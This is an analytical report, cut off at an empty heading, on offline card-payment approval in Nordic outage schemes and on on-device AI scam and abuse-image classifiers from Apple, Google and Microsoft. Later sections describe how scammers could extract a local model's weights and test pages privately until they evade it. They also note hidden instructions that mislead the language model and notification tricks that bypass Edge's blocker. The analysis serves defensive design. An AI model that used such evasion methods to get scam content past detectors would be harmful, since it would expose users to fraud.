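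Changes in liability make the figures harder to interpret. From October 2015, American network rules placed the loss from counterfeit cards on whichever party had not adopted chips, and most networks did the same for lost and stolen cards. The U.S. Payments Forum notes that most of the resulting claims against merchants involved fraud that issuers had previously absorbed. A merchant's losses could therefore rise without any increase in crime. The new rules also gave merchants a strong reason to install chip terminals, so the shift in liability and the chip technology may have reduced fraud together.

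Another possibility is that criminals moved from shops to remote purchases. Remote fraud made up 70 per cent of British card losses in 2016 and 71 per cent in 2025, so any lasting move must have happened mostly before 2016. The share rose from 76 per cent in 2019 to 79 per cent in 2020, but only because remote losses fell by a smaller proportion than other card losses.

### The missing figures for offline payments

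A direct test of offline approval would compare fraud on payments that terminals approved offline with fraud on payments that issuers approved online. The main published breakdowns do not allow this comparison, because their categories combine the two. UK Finance divides card losses by type of fraud and place. The French figures use payment channel, criminal method and region, and the EBA and ECB add a breakdown by strong customer authentication. Even the contactless fraud rate is a poor substitute, because contactless payments in British shops normally go online.

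Fraud statistics can also miss merchants' losses on offline payments that issuers later reject, just as the early French figures left out video shops' losses. To count these losses, merchants would need to report the value of the rejected payments and the reason for each rejection.

France offers the longest comparison. In 2008, when French terminals still approved many payments offline, fraud at the country's shops and machines was 0.015 per cent of the value paid. By 2025 the rate for domestic payments in person was 0.008 per cent. The earlier rate shows that a country can approve many payments offline and still have little fraud in shops, at least with chips and PINs. The offline controls may not have been the reason, since France had also made its cards harder to copy. The later fall could be due to more online authorization, better cards or better fraud scoring by issuers.

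Floor limits fell to zero on different dates in different countries, which could provide a better test. Researchers could compare shop fraud in the Philippines before and after October 2020 with fraud in a similar country whose limit did not change that year. The pandemic would have affected both countries, though their shop closures may have differed. The researchers would also need to account for the higher no-PIN limit that Visa introduced in the Philippines three months before the floor limit changed. Monthly records from Visa or its issuers would work better than national totals, especially if they showed whether each payment was approved offline or online.

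## The return of offline approval for network outages, 2022 to 2026

After floor limits fell to zero, many shops could not take cards without a working connection. Central banks in the Nordic countries have since pressed for cards that keep working in an outage. Under an agreement that took effect in Sweden on 1 July 2026, chip cards can approve purchases of food, medicine and fuel when the connection fails. Floor limits in the voucher era saved the cost of a telephone call, whereas the Swedish limit applies only after the terminal has tried to go online.

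### Why central banks wanted offline cards

In 2023 about nine in ten payments in Danish shops were digital. Kjemtrup's *Offline card payments as a payment contingency measure* (2023), an analysis for the Danish central bank, explains that cash would not replace them in a long outage because half of Danes carry less than 100 kroner or no cash at all, and cash machines need a connection too. In Norway, about 1,450 grocery shops pay out cash at the till, but this service doesn't work while terminals are using their offline backup, according to the Norwegian central bank's report *Financial infrastructure 2026* (Norges Bank, 2026).

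Kjemtrup worried more about a cyberattack or technical failure that took a week or more to repair than about short local faults. Large retailers had plans for short faults, and customers could go to another shop. In May 2025, *Nordic States Announce Offline Payments Plan After Damage to Cables* (Nawrocki, 2025) reported that five northern European countries were planning offline card payments as a backup. Norges Bank cites threat assessments that describe Norway's security situation in 2026 as the most serious since the Second World War.

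The central banks chose a technology that most people already carried. In the Norwegian finance ministry's *Forslag til tiltak for å styrke beredskapen i betalingssystemet* (2025), a working group considered new payment systems and a return to manual ones. It preferred to strengthen existing backups because the alternatives were expensive and might fail in a crisis if nobody used them day to day.

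### The Swedish agreement

A 2022 act makes the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, responsible for ensuring that people can pay in a crisis. In autumn 2024 the bank brought together six card issuers, Visa and Mastercard, four acquirers, and representatives of grocery, pharmacy and fuel companies. The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), a memo of 3 October, sets out what they agreed. A seventh issuer had joined by the start date, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026).

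Suppose a customer buys groceries for SEK 600 while the terminal's connection is down. The customer inserts the card and enters the PIN, and the terminal tries to contact the issuer. When that fails, the terminal requests approval from the card instead. The card approves the payment if it fits within the card's cumulative limit, a cap on the total the card may approve before it next goes online. The terminal stores the approved payment and sends it to the acquirer when the connection returns.

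A terminal with a zero floor limit would normally have requested a decline after failing to go online. The card networks therefore had to change their rules, and acquirers and shops had to load a new limit into the terminals.

| Condition | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Floor limit of at least SEK 2,000 | The size of one offline purchase |
| Cumulative limit in the chip, enough for a household's essentials for a week | The total spent on one card before it next goes online |
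| Physical card and PIN | Spending by a thief who doesn't know the PIN |
| Only shops that sell food, medicine or fuel | The kinds of goods a thief can get |
| Online attempt first | Offline approval while the connection is working |
| Storage for up to seven days of payments | How long a shop can keep selling offline |

Both amounts are minimums that guarantee honest customers a certain amount of shopping. Card networks and issuers may choose higher figures, and the caps on losses depend on those. The agreement is also a statement of aims, which each party "shall strive" to meet.

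The restriction to essentials is looser than it sounds because the card networks identify eligible shops by merchant category code, a number that describes the type of business. A supermarket has the same code whether the customer buys bread or something easy to resell, so the code alone doesn't exclude luxuries. Among petrol stations, the scheme covers only those with staff.

The online attempt prevents routine offline approval, but it cannot show why the connection failed. A thief or dishonest shopkeeper might create a local outage by unplugging the terminal. The agreement makes retailers responsible for preventing such abuse but does not specify how they should detect it.

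An outage also disables some of the other controls on chip payments. Random transaction selection has no effect if the terminal can't send the selected payment anywhere, and an owner's report of a stolen card doesn't reach the shop. Most of the protection therefore comes from the amount limits, the PIN and offline data authentication. The memo doesn't specify which authentication method to use, although the choice matters because the cumulative limit works only on a genuine card.

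The issuer bears the risk on payments that follow these rules and chooses the cumulative limit, which must be high enough to cover a week's essentials. Swedish issuers therefore have more control over how much they can lose than issuers had in the voucher era, although the networks still set the limit for each purchase.

### A worked example of the exposure

The Riksbank agrees the cumulative limit separately with each issuer and does not publish the amount. Suppose the cumulative limit is SEK 3,000 and the floor limit is SEK 2,000. A thief who has stolen a card and watched the owner enter the PIN makes purchases of SEK 1,500 during an outage.

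The thief can make two purchases, for a total of SEK 3,000, before the card refuses. If only the floor limit applied, five such purchases a day for a week would total SEK 52,500. If the owner had already spent SEK 1,200 offline, the thief could spend only SEK 1,800. Raising the floor limit to SEK 4,000 would let the thief spend the SEK 3,000 in one purchase, but no more than that.

An issuer with a million such cards could have as much as SEK 3 billion in purchases it had not approved in advance. Most would be ordinary groceries, and the issuer would collect the money afterwards. If 1 per cent of the cards used their full allowance and the issuer recovered none of that money, it would lose SEK 30 million. That percentage is also an assumption, and the true share could depend on how long the outage lasted and whether people expected to have to pay.

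The cumulative limit applies to a card, not a person, so a customer with two cards has two allowances. Kjemtrup mentions this as an advantage for households, which can also use the second card if the first one breaks. It also doubles the banks' possible loss on that customer.

Issuers usually keep offline limits secret, partly because they cannot block a card or check a balance during an outage. But customers trying to feed a family need to know roughly how much they can spend. Kjemtrup suggests that banks may have to both disclose and relax their limits during an outage.

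### Iceland's activation rule

Iceland's published limit allows each card issued to an adult to make offline payments of up to 50,000 krónur, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Offline card payments* (2026). The customer must insert a physical card and enter the PIN, and can buy only necessities such as groceries, fuel or medicine. Issuers may set a higher limit on some cards and allow other goods.

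Only cards issued before 1 July 2026 need to be activated for offline payments. The owner must make one purchase by inserting the card and entering the PIN, which updates the chip with the authorization. The central bank expected activation to be possible from 1 July but warned that some service providers might take longer.

Someone who always pays by phone could therefore own an eligible card that doesn't work in an outage. Activation is easy, but customers have to do it while the network is still working. They also need to know their PINs, because they can't look them up in a banking app without a connection. Norges Bank similarly advises Norwegians to use their physical cards regularly with the chip and PIN, which updates any preparedness functions on the card.

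Swedish issuers can also update existing cards by script, a command that the issuer sends in its reply to an online payment and the terminal passes to the card. Cryptomathic's *Mastering Offline Card Updates* reports that from 2027 Mastercard recommends that issuers be able to change offline spending settings this way. As reported, the recommendation doesn't set a new spending limit. Cryptomathic sells software for such updates and doesn't quote the Mastercard document, so its account is weak evidence of the exact terms.

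Such updates would let an issuer start a new customer on a low limit and raise it later, or lower the limit of a customer who had stopped repaying debts. They can't help once an outage has begun. *On card-based payments during prolonged disruptions* (2025), a report by the trade body Finance Finland, points out that nobody can change a card's settings without access to the authorization network. Customers who reach their limits on the fifth day of an outage must find another way to pay.

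### Denmark and Norway

Denmark uses both chip approval and deferred authorization. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Payment recommendations for merchants in physical commerce* explains that chip approval works with all cards on Dankort, the national debit network, and with most Danish Mastercards. Visa allows it only in certain situations and types of shop. Chip approval requires a physical card and a PIN. Deferred authorization also works with foreign cards and phone wallets such as Apple Pay, which helps customers who have left their cards at home.

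By spring 2026, all adults with a Danish card could pay offline by card or phone for at least a week in most nationwide supermarket chains, according to the Danish Payments Council's *Status of the card payment contingency measure in Denmark*. The council expected 40 per cent of pharmacies to join in June and the rest by the end of September. Eighty per cent of Danes had at least one card they could use offline in most other shops.

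Danish offline limits vary widely. Kjemtrup found that issuers typically allowed a few thousand kroner offline on international cards and considerably more on Dankort. The average person spent about 100 kroner a day on food, medicine and fuel, and a family of four about 250, so ten days of essentials would cost 1,000 kroner for one person or 2,500 for the family. A Nets guide for shop staff (2025) gives a Dankort limit of 20,000 kroner per card, enough for 200 days of one person's essentials. This limit is ample for emergencies, but it allows much larger losses than one based on a week's shopping.

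Norway's scheme relies on BankAxept, the national card network. Finansdepartementet's report describes a backup that guarantees payment to the merchant for the first six hours after a terminal loses its connection. Since 2021, shops that sell essentials have been able to join an extended version that lasts up to seven days. Grocery, pharmacy and fuel chains have joined.

BankAxept requires manual authorization from the issuer for a purchase over NOK 2,500. Below that amount, the customer enters a PIN, or signs and shows identification. These rules are similar to those used for paper vouchers.

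The working group proposed extending the seven days to four weeks because repairs after a severe attack might take longer than the original designers had assumed. This would increase the banks' risk. Without another limit, someone spending NOK 1,000 a day from an empty account could run up a debt of NOK 28,000 in four weeks, compared with NOK 7,000 in one. The group suggested amount limits in the cards as one remedy. It left open who should bear the losses in a long outage, although a government committee had said the state might take part of the risk.

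| Scheme | Published amount | Period | Phone wallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | At least SEK 2,000 per purchase, plus a cumulative limit for a week's essentials | Up to 7 days | No |
| Iceland | ISK 50,000 per card, or more if the issuer allows it | Not stated | No |
| Denmark, supermarkets and pharmacies | No common limit stated | At least a week | Yes |
| Norway, extended BankAxept backup | Manual authorization above NOK 2,500 | Up to 7 days | No |

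Phone payments are a growing problem for the schemes that require a physical card. In Norway, phone payments at terminals rose from 12 per cent of shop payments in 2024 to 27 per cent in 2025. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) recommends an offline version of Swish, the Swedish banks' mobile payment service. The Riksbank is investigating this with Swish and its owner banks. Iceland's central bank also plans to work on phone and watch payments.

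### Deferred authorization and the merchant's risk

The American industry guide *Merchant Processing During Communications Disruptions* (EMV Connection, 2016) describes how a merchant can combine chip approval with deferred authorization. After a failed online attempt, the terminal first requests approval from the card. If the amount is above an offline limit, the terminal requests a decline, but the merchant can still defer the payment by keeping the card's earlier request for online approval (the ARQC).

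The issuer may still approve a payment that the card refuses at this point, because the chip may have reached its offline limit while the account holds plenty of money. In that case, deferral allows a sale that requiring the chip's approval would have prevented.

According to Finance Finland, the issuer carries the risk if the customer uses a physical card and PIN and the chip permits the purchase, while the merchant carries it for contactless cards, phones and purchases beyond the chip's limits. If two customers of the same bank each spent €40, one with a card and PIN that the chip permitted and the other by phone, the shop would be sure of payment only from the first.

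Deferred payments also have no shared cap across shops. A customer with an empty account could buy €40 of groceries in each of ten shops, and no shop would know about the other purchases. Finance Finland suggests that merchants cap the amount or restrict what customers can buy. It says that issuers later approve most deferred payments, but it gives no percentage.

The delay also makes the issuer's checks harder. The card's transaction counter might number a pharmacy purchase 41 and a supermarket purchase 42. If the supermarket reconnects first, the issuer receives 42 before 41. EMV Connection reports that card networks warn issuers against declining payments just because the numbers arrive out of order. Issuers can still use the counter to find duplicate payments.

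A merchant can take a greater risk with a force post, which submits the payment for settlement without asking the issuer for approval. EMV Connection says issuers should try to process such a payment unless the account is delinquent or they have closed or suspended it for fraud. The merchant may still bear the loss if somebody disputes the payment.

### When the issuer is unreachable

Sometimes the shop's connection works but the issuer's computers are down. The card network can then approve or decline the payment on the issuer's behalf, which is called stand-in processing. Neither the card nor the merchant has to decide alone, and the customer may not notice any difference.

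The network has more information than a disconnected terminal because it handles a card's payments at many shops. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* provide for cumulative limits and validation of the chip's cryptogram in stand-in processing. Visa also has a version in which a machine-learning model estimates how the issuer would have decided. Such an estimate can fit a customer's habits better than a fixed limit, but it cannot account for a theft that the owner has reported only to the unreachable bank.

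The Norwegian working group wanted separate stand-in limits for essential goods. Banks might then allow stand-in processing for longer, because customers could buy food but not goods that are easy to resell. The limits matter most if a bank loses its own data, because card purchases within the stand-in limit may be the only payments its customers can make until it has rebuilt its systems.

Mastercard has another fallback, X-Code, for when neither the issuer nor the stand-in service can decide. *Card Network Mandates*, a summary of network rule changes by the payment technology company SoFi Tech Solutions, says that Mastercard was extending X-Code from 2 June 2026 to payments that use a substitute card number. Neither X-Code nor stand-in processing helps a shop whose own line is down, because the payment request never reaches the network.

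### Evidence from real outages

On 28 April 2025, a blackout in Spain and Portugal shut down many payment terminals and cash machines. *Open For Business*, an Oliver Wyman report commissioned by Visa, says deferred authorization kept Visa cards working at many merchants. The case shows that deferral can work in a major outage, but the report does not give the number of payments or the share that issuers later declined, so the cost to merchants is unclear. Terminals also need backup power to approve payments offline during a blackout.

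Nets, the Danish payment processor, had an outage in 2025. Payment Expert (2025) reports that shops had an offline option, mainly for physical cards that combined Dankort with another brand, but many merchants didn't know about it or had not set it up. Danmarks Nationalbank now advises shops to train staff to activate offline payments and to test their plans regularly.

Norway has the longest experience with a week-long backup. The working group judged in 2025 that seven days had been enough so far, but it published no figures for use, fraud or unpaid purchases.

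There appear to be no published results yet from the Swedish and Icelandic schemes that began in July 2026. The Riksbank's *Offline payments*, a guide updated on 6 July, explains the steps and lists the participants but gives no figures on use or losses. Even without a national crisis, local faults should gradually provide some data, because issuers can count the offline payments they fail to collect. They would need to separate theft from overspending, since a PIN deters a thief but not a cardholder with an empty account. Losses in a brief local fault could also be much lower than in a week-long outage, when everyone would know the banks could not check balances.

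## On-device AI classifiers that refer cases to a server, 2021 to 2026

Some on-device classifiers that look for scams or illegal images act on what they find, while others send evidence to a server for a decision. Apple proposed a system of the second kind in 2021 and withdrew it in 2022. Google added a local model to Chrome in 2025 to spot scam pages, then moved the work to its servers in October 2026. Microsoft still runs Edge's scam detector on the device.

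### Apple's plan to match photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in photos users uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. The phone would calculate a NeuralHash, a short code based on a picture's main features, and compare it with a stored list of codes for pictures that child safety organisations had identified. The system was not meant to recognise new abuse images.

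The phone would not be able to read the result of the comparison. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary*, a technique called private set intersection would hide the result from the user and let Apple learn of a match, but nothing about codes that did not match. The phone would encrypt the result, the NeuralHash and a reduced version of the picture in a safety voucher, and upload the voucher with the photo.

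Apple could not read any voucher until an account had passed a set number of matches. *FAQ about Apple's Expanded Protections for Children*, a discussion on the TidBITS forum, gives this threshold as 30, citing the Apple executive Craig Federighi. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, Pinkas describes the two layers of encryption that enforce this threshold. The server could open the outer layer only if the photo matched. That layer contained the photo's details, still encrypted under the second layer, and one share of the second layer's key.

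The simplest case of such sharing has a threshold of two. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each matching photo reveals one point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Two points determine the line, and therefore the key. A higher threshold uses a curve that takes more points to determine.

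The threshold also protected innocent users from chance errors. Suppose an innocent photo has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching by mistake, and an account holds 10,000 photos. The account would average ten false matches, so a system that acted on a single match would flag almost every account of that size. The chance of 30 or more false matches would be about 1 in 4 million.

Apple claimed a much lower chance of a false positive, one in a trillion, according to *Apple’s CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021). Any such figure depends on how independent the errors are. Ten photos of the same scene, taken seconds apart, might all match by mistake. Apple planned a second check on its servers, after which staff would look at the flagged pictures and decide whether they were CSAM. *FAQ about Apple's Expanded Protections for Children* adds that law enforcement would be told only if they were.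 Pinkas notes that the system gave users no direct feedback, so they would see nothing before that point.

The main public objection concerned government misuse rather than error rates. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports that some security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared that governments could use the system for mass surveillance. The same software could look for any picture on the list, including a political one. Apple replied that the list would contain only entries submitted independently by at least two organisations in countries under different governments. This would stop one government from adding a picture on its own, but not two that cooperated, and users could not check the list because it was encrypted on their phones. Because Apple withdrew the plan, its estimate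 of false positives was never tested in normal use.

### Chrome's local model for scam pages

Chrome warns users about dangerous websites through Safe Browsing, a Google service that keeps lists of them. Chrome has long used local detection to find sites missing from the lists. *Safe Browsing*, a copy of a design document for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes a model that checks the pages a user visits for phishing, in which a fake page steals passwords or other details. Google (2012) explained that its servers returned a result to Chrome, which then warned the user. Today, if a page fails a phishing check, Chrome may send its full address to Safe Browsing, according to Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private*.

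In May 2025 Google added a language model to this arrangement. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, describe how it dealt with pages that falsely claim a computer is infected and urge the user to call for help:

1. Chrome watched for features typical of such scams, for example a page that took control of the keyboard.
2. If it found one, it gave the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a small language model stored on the device, which extracted signals such as the purpose of the page.
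3. Chrome sent those signals to Safe Browsing, which combined them with other information about the site and made the final decision.
4. If Safe Browsing judged the page a likely scam, Chrome covered it with a warning.

Chrome sent the signals only for people who had chosen Enhanced Protection, an optional mode of Safe Browsing. Everyone else benefited later, when Google added newly found sites to its lists.

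Bawa and colleagues explain that running the model only occasionally saved computing power. It probably also reduced false alarms, because scam pages are rare. Suppose 100 of every million page visits are to scams, and a model catches 90 per cent of scams but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of legitimate pages. If it examined every page, it would catch 90 scams and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 8 per cent of its warnings would be right. If the first step passed the model every scam but only 1 per cent of legitimate pages, the model would still catch 90 scams but raise only about 10 false alarms, so 90 per cent of its warnings would be right. The real improvement would be smaller, because legitimate pages that take over the keyboard are harder to tell from scams than other legitimate pages are.

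These numbers are invented, because Bawa and colleagues give no error rates. They say Google wanted to detect scams on the device because the average malicious site existed for less than ten minutes and could disappear before Google's crawlers (programs that visit pages automatically) found it. Some sites also showed crawlers a harmless page and real visitors a scam.

### Chrome's move to a server model

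On 20 October 2026, Google announced that Enhanced Protection now used a more powerful Gemini model on its servers. The new model also checks for fake antivirus alerts and fake browser updates, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (2026). It assesses which brand a page represents, what the page is for and how likely it is to be a scam. Safe Browsing still makes the final decision, based on the model's assessment, the domain's reputation and other signals.

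Punto Informatico's *Google Chrome* links the move to hardware, since the earlier feature worked only on devices that could run the model. Google had promised in *Go behind the browser with Chrome’s new AI features* to extend the local Gemini Nano protection to fake viruses and fake giveaways.

The move keeps most of the advantages that Google had claimed for local detection. A server can assess a short-lived page, or one that hides from crawlers, as long as the text comes from the user's browser. Users lose some privacy, because page text now leaves the device. Google says that Chrome sends the text only when a site shows strong signs of a scam, and that Google doesn't log it, keep it or train models on it. An earlier check must therefore pick out the pages to send, and any scam it misses never reaches the server model.

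Google also introduced a milder warning for suspicious sites that it is less sure about. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, explains that the user can leave such a site or mark it as safe. Sites that Google is confident are dangerous still get a full-page red warning. Google said the milder warning would let it safely warn people about more pages.

A warning is worthwhile if the chance that a page is a scam exceeds a break-even point of *c* ÷ (*c* + *b*), where *c* is the harm of interrupting a legitimate visit and *b* is the benefit of interrupting a scam. If *c* and *b* are both 1, the break-even point is 50 per cent. A milder warning might reduce *c* to 0.25, which lowers the break-even point to 20 per cent. But if half of the people on scam pages ignored it, *b* would fall to 0.5 and the break-even point would rise to 33 per cent. Google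 would need to know how often people ignore the milder warning to set its threshold well.

Google has not published the threshold. Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, notes that Google also did not say how many more warnings it expected, which patterns cause them, or how the owner of a wrongly flagged site could appeal.

In the announcement, Google says people with Enhanced Protection are ten times safer from scams than those with Standard Protection, but Help Net Security reports that this figure compares the average number of warnings shown to each group. More warnings could mean that Chrome stopped more scams, but also that it raised more false alarms or that people who chose Enhanced Protection visited riskier sites. A count of people in each group who lost money or passwords would be better evidence, though Google may have no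 way to collect it.

### Edge's scareware blocker

Microsoft's scareware blocker deals with the same fake virus alerts, but it acts without waiting for a server. *Stand up to scareware with scareware blocker* (2025) announced a preview in January 2025 and describes a computer vision model that compares full-screen pages with thousands of sample scams. If a page looks like a scam, Edge leaves full-screen mode, stops the sound, and shows a warning with a small picture of the page. The user can then close the page or continue.

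At first, a detection reached Microsoft's servers only if the user reported it. The report, which could include a screenshot, went to Defender SmartScreen, the service that blocks known dangerous sites in Edge. If the user didn't report the page, Edge discarded it. The local model could therefore protect one person from a scam while everyone else who encountered it still had to rely on their own copy of the blocker.

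According to Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025), each user report during the preview protected another 50 users on average. But the reports often came late. In one scam that impersonated the police, 30 per cent of the people targeted had seen the page before the first report arrived.

Edge 142, released in the autumn of 2025, therefore added a sensor that can notify SmartScreen as soon as the blocker detects something. The notice contains no screenshot and no data beyond what SmartScreen already receives. SmartScreen can then confirm the scam and block it for everyone, while the first person to encounter it still decides whether to continue. Microsoft initially left the sensor off by default but intended to turn it on for people who use SmartScreen. Microsoft's feature page, *Scareware blocker*, now includes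 instructions for turning the sensor off, which suggests that Microsoft may have since turned it on for them.

Microsoft also sped up its handling of reports. When the police scam reappeared on a new site, SmartScreen began blocking it after it had reached only 5 per cent of its targets, compared with the 30 per cent who had seen it the first time before anyone reported it. The comparison slightly understates the improvement, because only the 5 per cent includes the time SmartScreen took to respond. But it covers only two appearances of one scam, and an early report the second time could explain much of the difference. Microsoft gives no average for all scams.

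In late 2026, Edge still analysed pages locally. Microsoft turns the blocker on by default on computers with more than 2 GB of memory and enough processor cores, and does not offer it on the weakest machines. Google dealt with the same hardware problem by moving its model to a server.

Scammers had also found a way around the blocker by using website notifications, which may continue after the user who allowed them has closed the page. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft Edge blocca le notifiche pericolose dei siti* reports that many scams now start this way, avoiding both the full-screen check and SmartScreen. From version 156, the blocker also turns off scam notifications automatically. Edge tells the user at the next restart and lists the blocked sites in its settings.

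### Scam detection that stays on the phone

Google uses a different design for private conversations. Since March 2025, its Messages and Phone apps have offered Scam Detection, which alerts the user to signs of a scam in texts and calls. PYMNTS's *Google Expands AI Tools to Combat Evolving Scam Tactics* cites Google's statement that all processing stays on the device. The user therefore makes the final decision without a further check by a server.

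This arrangement suits phone calls, because few people would want a company to receive what they say to their family or doctor. But it gives Google less chance to learn from the model's mistakes. If the model misses a scam call, Google may never find out unless the victim reports it. A server that receives doubtful cases can compare similar ones from many people.

| System | What the device does | What it sends for a decision | Who makes the final decision | What the user sees |
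|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's plan, 2021 | Compares photos with a list but doesn't learn the result | An encrypted voucher with each uploaded photo | Apple's staff | Nothing |
| Chrome, 2025 | Extracts signals from pages with scam-like features | The signals | Safe Browsing | Full-page warning |
| Chrome, October 2026 | Sends pages with strong signs of a scam | Page text | Safe Browsing | Red or milder warning |
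| Edge | Interrupts full-screen pages that look like scams | A notice, if the sensor is on | The user for that visit, SmartScreen for blocking the site | Warning and a choice |
| Google Messages and Phone | Looks for scams in texts and calls | Nothing | The user | Alert |

### What independent tests can show

Neither Google nor Microsoft has given a rate of missed scams or false alarms in its posts on these detectors. Microsoft says that its blocker may miss scams and asks users to report legitimate pages it stops, but it does not say how many they have reported. Relative figures do not reveal these rates either. Chrome Unboxed reports that an earlier local phishing model in Chrome was 2.5 times better at identifying malicious sites than the one before, which could mean an improvement from 10 to 25 per cent or from 36 to 90 per cent.

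In January 2026, the laboratory AV-Comparatives tested six browsers on 250 phishing addresses and 250 legitimate ones. According to Clubic's *Microsoft Edge laisse passer 30% des URL malveillantes* (2026), Edge blocked 70 per cent of the phishing addresses, Chrome 72 per cent and Firefox 75 per cent, while two browsers from security companies each blocked 94 per cent. None of the browsers blocked a legitimate address.

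Edge and Chrome differed by only five addresses, too few to show that either is better. There were no false alarms in 250 cases, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, someone who visited 1,000 unfamiliar pages would get about 12 false warnings.

The test also measured whole browsers, so it is probably weak evidence about the local models. The laboratory used the browsers as supplied, but Chrome's Gemini checks run only if the user turns on Enhanced Protection. Edge's blocker examines full-screen pages, whereas a typical phishing page is an ordinary login form. To measure the local models, a laboratory would have to run each browser with the model on and off, using new scareware pages that were not yet on any blocklist.

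### What changes when someone copies the model

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output. A model that runs on a phone or computer needs its weights on that device, so somebody may be able to extract them and run a copy elsewhere. Gangwar recalls that some Chrome users found the local Gemini model's weights file, weights.bin, and mistook it for malware.

A scammer with a working copy of the model can test a page privately before publishing it, changing the page until the copy no longer flags it. The model's owner sees none of the failed attempts. By contrast, a fraudster who tested payments at a real terminal risked a referral each time.

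Suppose each new version of a scam page has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the model. If the scammer has to test on a live system, and each failure carries a 5 per cent risk that the owner notices and blocks the whole operation, the chance of getting a version through before being blocked is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 per cent. With a private copy of the model, failures carry no risk. The scammer then needs 100 attempts on average and has a 95 per cent chance of success within 299, which is easily manageable if a computer makes the changes and runs the tests.

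The calculation assumes that every version would work equally well as a scam. But the features that lead the model to flag a page may be the ones that frighten people into calling the number. Removing the full-screen alarm might get the page past the model but also make it fool far fewer visitors. The 1 per cent chance also applies to random changes, and someone who can see the model's score for each version could probably improve the page faster.

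How much a private copy of the local model helps a scammer depends on which pages the server checks afterwards. Suppose the server would catch 70 per cent of the pages that pass the local model, using the site's reputation and reports from other users. A scammer's page that passes locally then has a 30 per cent chance of success if the server checks every page, but faces no further check if the server examines only pages that the local model flags.

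Chrome's 2025 design was partly protected in this way. Chrome sent Gemini Nano's signals to Safe Browsing, which combined them with information that was not on the device. A scammer with a copy of the model could have shaped a page so that the signals looked harmless, but could not have tested how Safe Browsing would combine them with, for example, the fact that the domain was newly registered. Edge's sensor gives less protection because it reports only pages that the blocker has flagged. SmartScreen still checks unfamiliar sites itself, but the sensor would not alert it to a scam tuned to pass the local model.

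Apple's plan went further by hiding the result of each match from the phone. Someone who extracted the NeuralHash software could have calculated the code for any picture, but could not have told whether that code was on the list, because the list was unreadable. Honest users could not check the list either. Edge cannot hide its result, because a warning is useful only if the user sees it. An attacker can therefore do some private testing without extracting anything. Extracting the weights makes the tests faster and may reveal how close a page came to being flagged.

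Bawa and colleagues mention work on two possible weaknesses: hidden instructions in a page that mislead the language model, and pages that time their behaviour to avoid the check. They do not discuss model extraction, and neither do Microsoft's two announcements of its blocker. Even a reliable figure for how many apps have extractable models would not establish the risk for Chrome or Edge, because an extracted file may be useless without the code that prepares its inputs, and a determined attacker may extract a model that an automated survey of many apps could not.

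Frequent updates would make a scammer's copy of a model less useful, because a page that passes one version may fail the next. But a local model changes only as devices download the new version, and the scammer can download it too. A server model can change for everyone at once without giving scammers a copy. Chrome's move to a server therefore makes it much harder to test pages privately against its main model, although Google has not given this as a reason.

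The move also makes independent testing harder. Researchers can run a local model on thousands of legitimate and fraudulent pages and publish its error rates without the owner's permission. With a server model, they can send test pages only through the browser, and the owner can limit their requests or change the model during the study. Since neither company has published error rates for these detectors, outside researchers could currently learn more about Edge's model than about Chrome's.

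## Which payment controls carry over to on-device classifiers

Two payment controls carry over well to on-device classifiers: random selection, and the rule that a later check may make an outcome stricter but not more lenient. The others carry over only in part, because they depend on features of payments that messages and web pages lack. This comparison is original analysis, as there appears to be no published work that makes it, and nobody has tested it on a deployed classifier.

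Which payment controls carry over depends largely on who would want to defeat the classifier. A scam detector protects the phone's owner from other people, so the owner has no reason to tamper with it. A detector of illegal images may be used against the owner, who has the phone and can change its software.

| Payment control | Classifier counterpart | What made it work in payments | Does that hold? |
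|---|---|---|---|
| Amount cap | Cap on what a local decision can affect | The terminal knows the amount, which limits the loss | Rarely |
| Random selection | Random audit of passes | The thief cannot predict or change the draw | Yes, if the adversary doesn't control the device that draws |
| Counters | Forced check after a set number of passes | The chip protects the count, and a referral tests the whole card | In part |
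| One-way escalation | Any check can refer an item, and none can cancel a referral | A needless referral costs little | Yes, except where referral exposes private content |
| Authenticated evidence | Signed report of the local result | Every card has its own secret key | In part |
| Later reconciliation | User reports and rechecks | Merchants submit every sale, and customers see their bills | Only for harm that somebody notices |
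| Allocation of loss | Provider pays for missed items | Losses are sums of money, and contracts assign them | Rarely |

### Amount caps and estimated scores

A terminal has the exact amount of a payment, and that amount is the loss if it wrongly approves the payment. Whether a classifier refers a message usually depends on its own score, an estimate of how likely the message is to be a scam. The score can be wrong, and it doesn't measure how much harm the message could do.

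Voucher-era shops could compare a payment with the break-even point *c*/*p*, the cost of a referral divided by the chance of catching a fraud. They had only a rough figure for *p*, but they knew the size of the payment. A classifier has to estimate *p* and seldom has a figure for the amount at stake. Suppose a referral costs the equivalent of £0.01 in computing and lost privacy, and the model estimates the chance of a scam at 1 in 10,000. Referral is then worthwhile if the victim would lose more than £100 to the scam. If the true chance is ten times higher, the break-even loss is only £10, and the model has been handling messages on the device that it should have referred. A floor limit would at least have capped the loss on each of those messages.

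Some harms also have no equivalent of allowing only small payments, because a single abuse image or leaked password may do the full damage.

A cap can still work where software can measure a quantity exactly, such as how many people a message will reach or how much money a transfer will move. An app could let the local model decide alone about a message to one existing contact, but require a server check before sending the same message to 1,000 strangers. Rewording the message would not change the number of recipients, but the sender could split the list into batches, as fraudsters split sales, so the app would have to count recipients across recent messages.

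### When local confidence is a sound basis for referral

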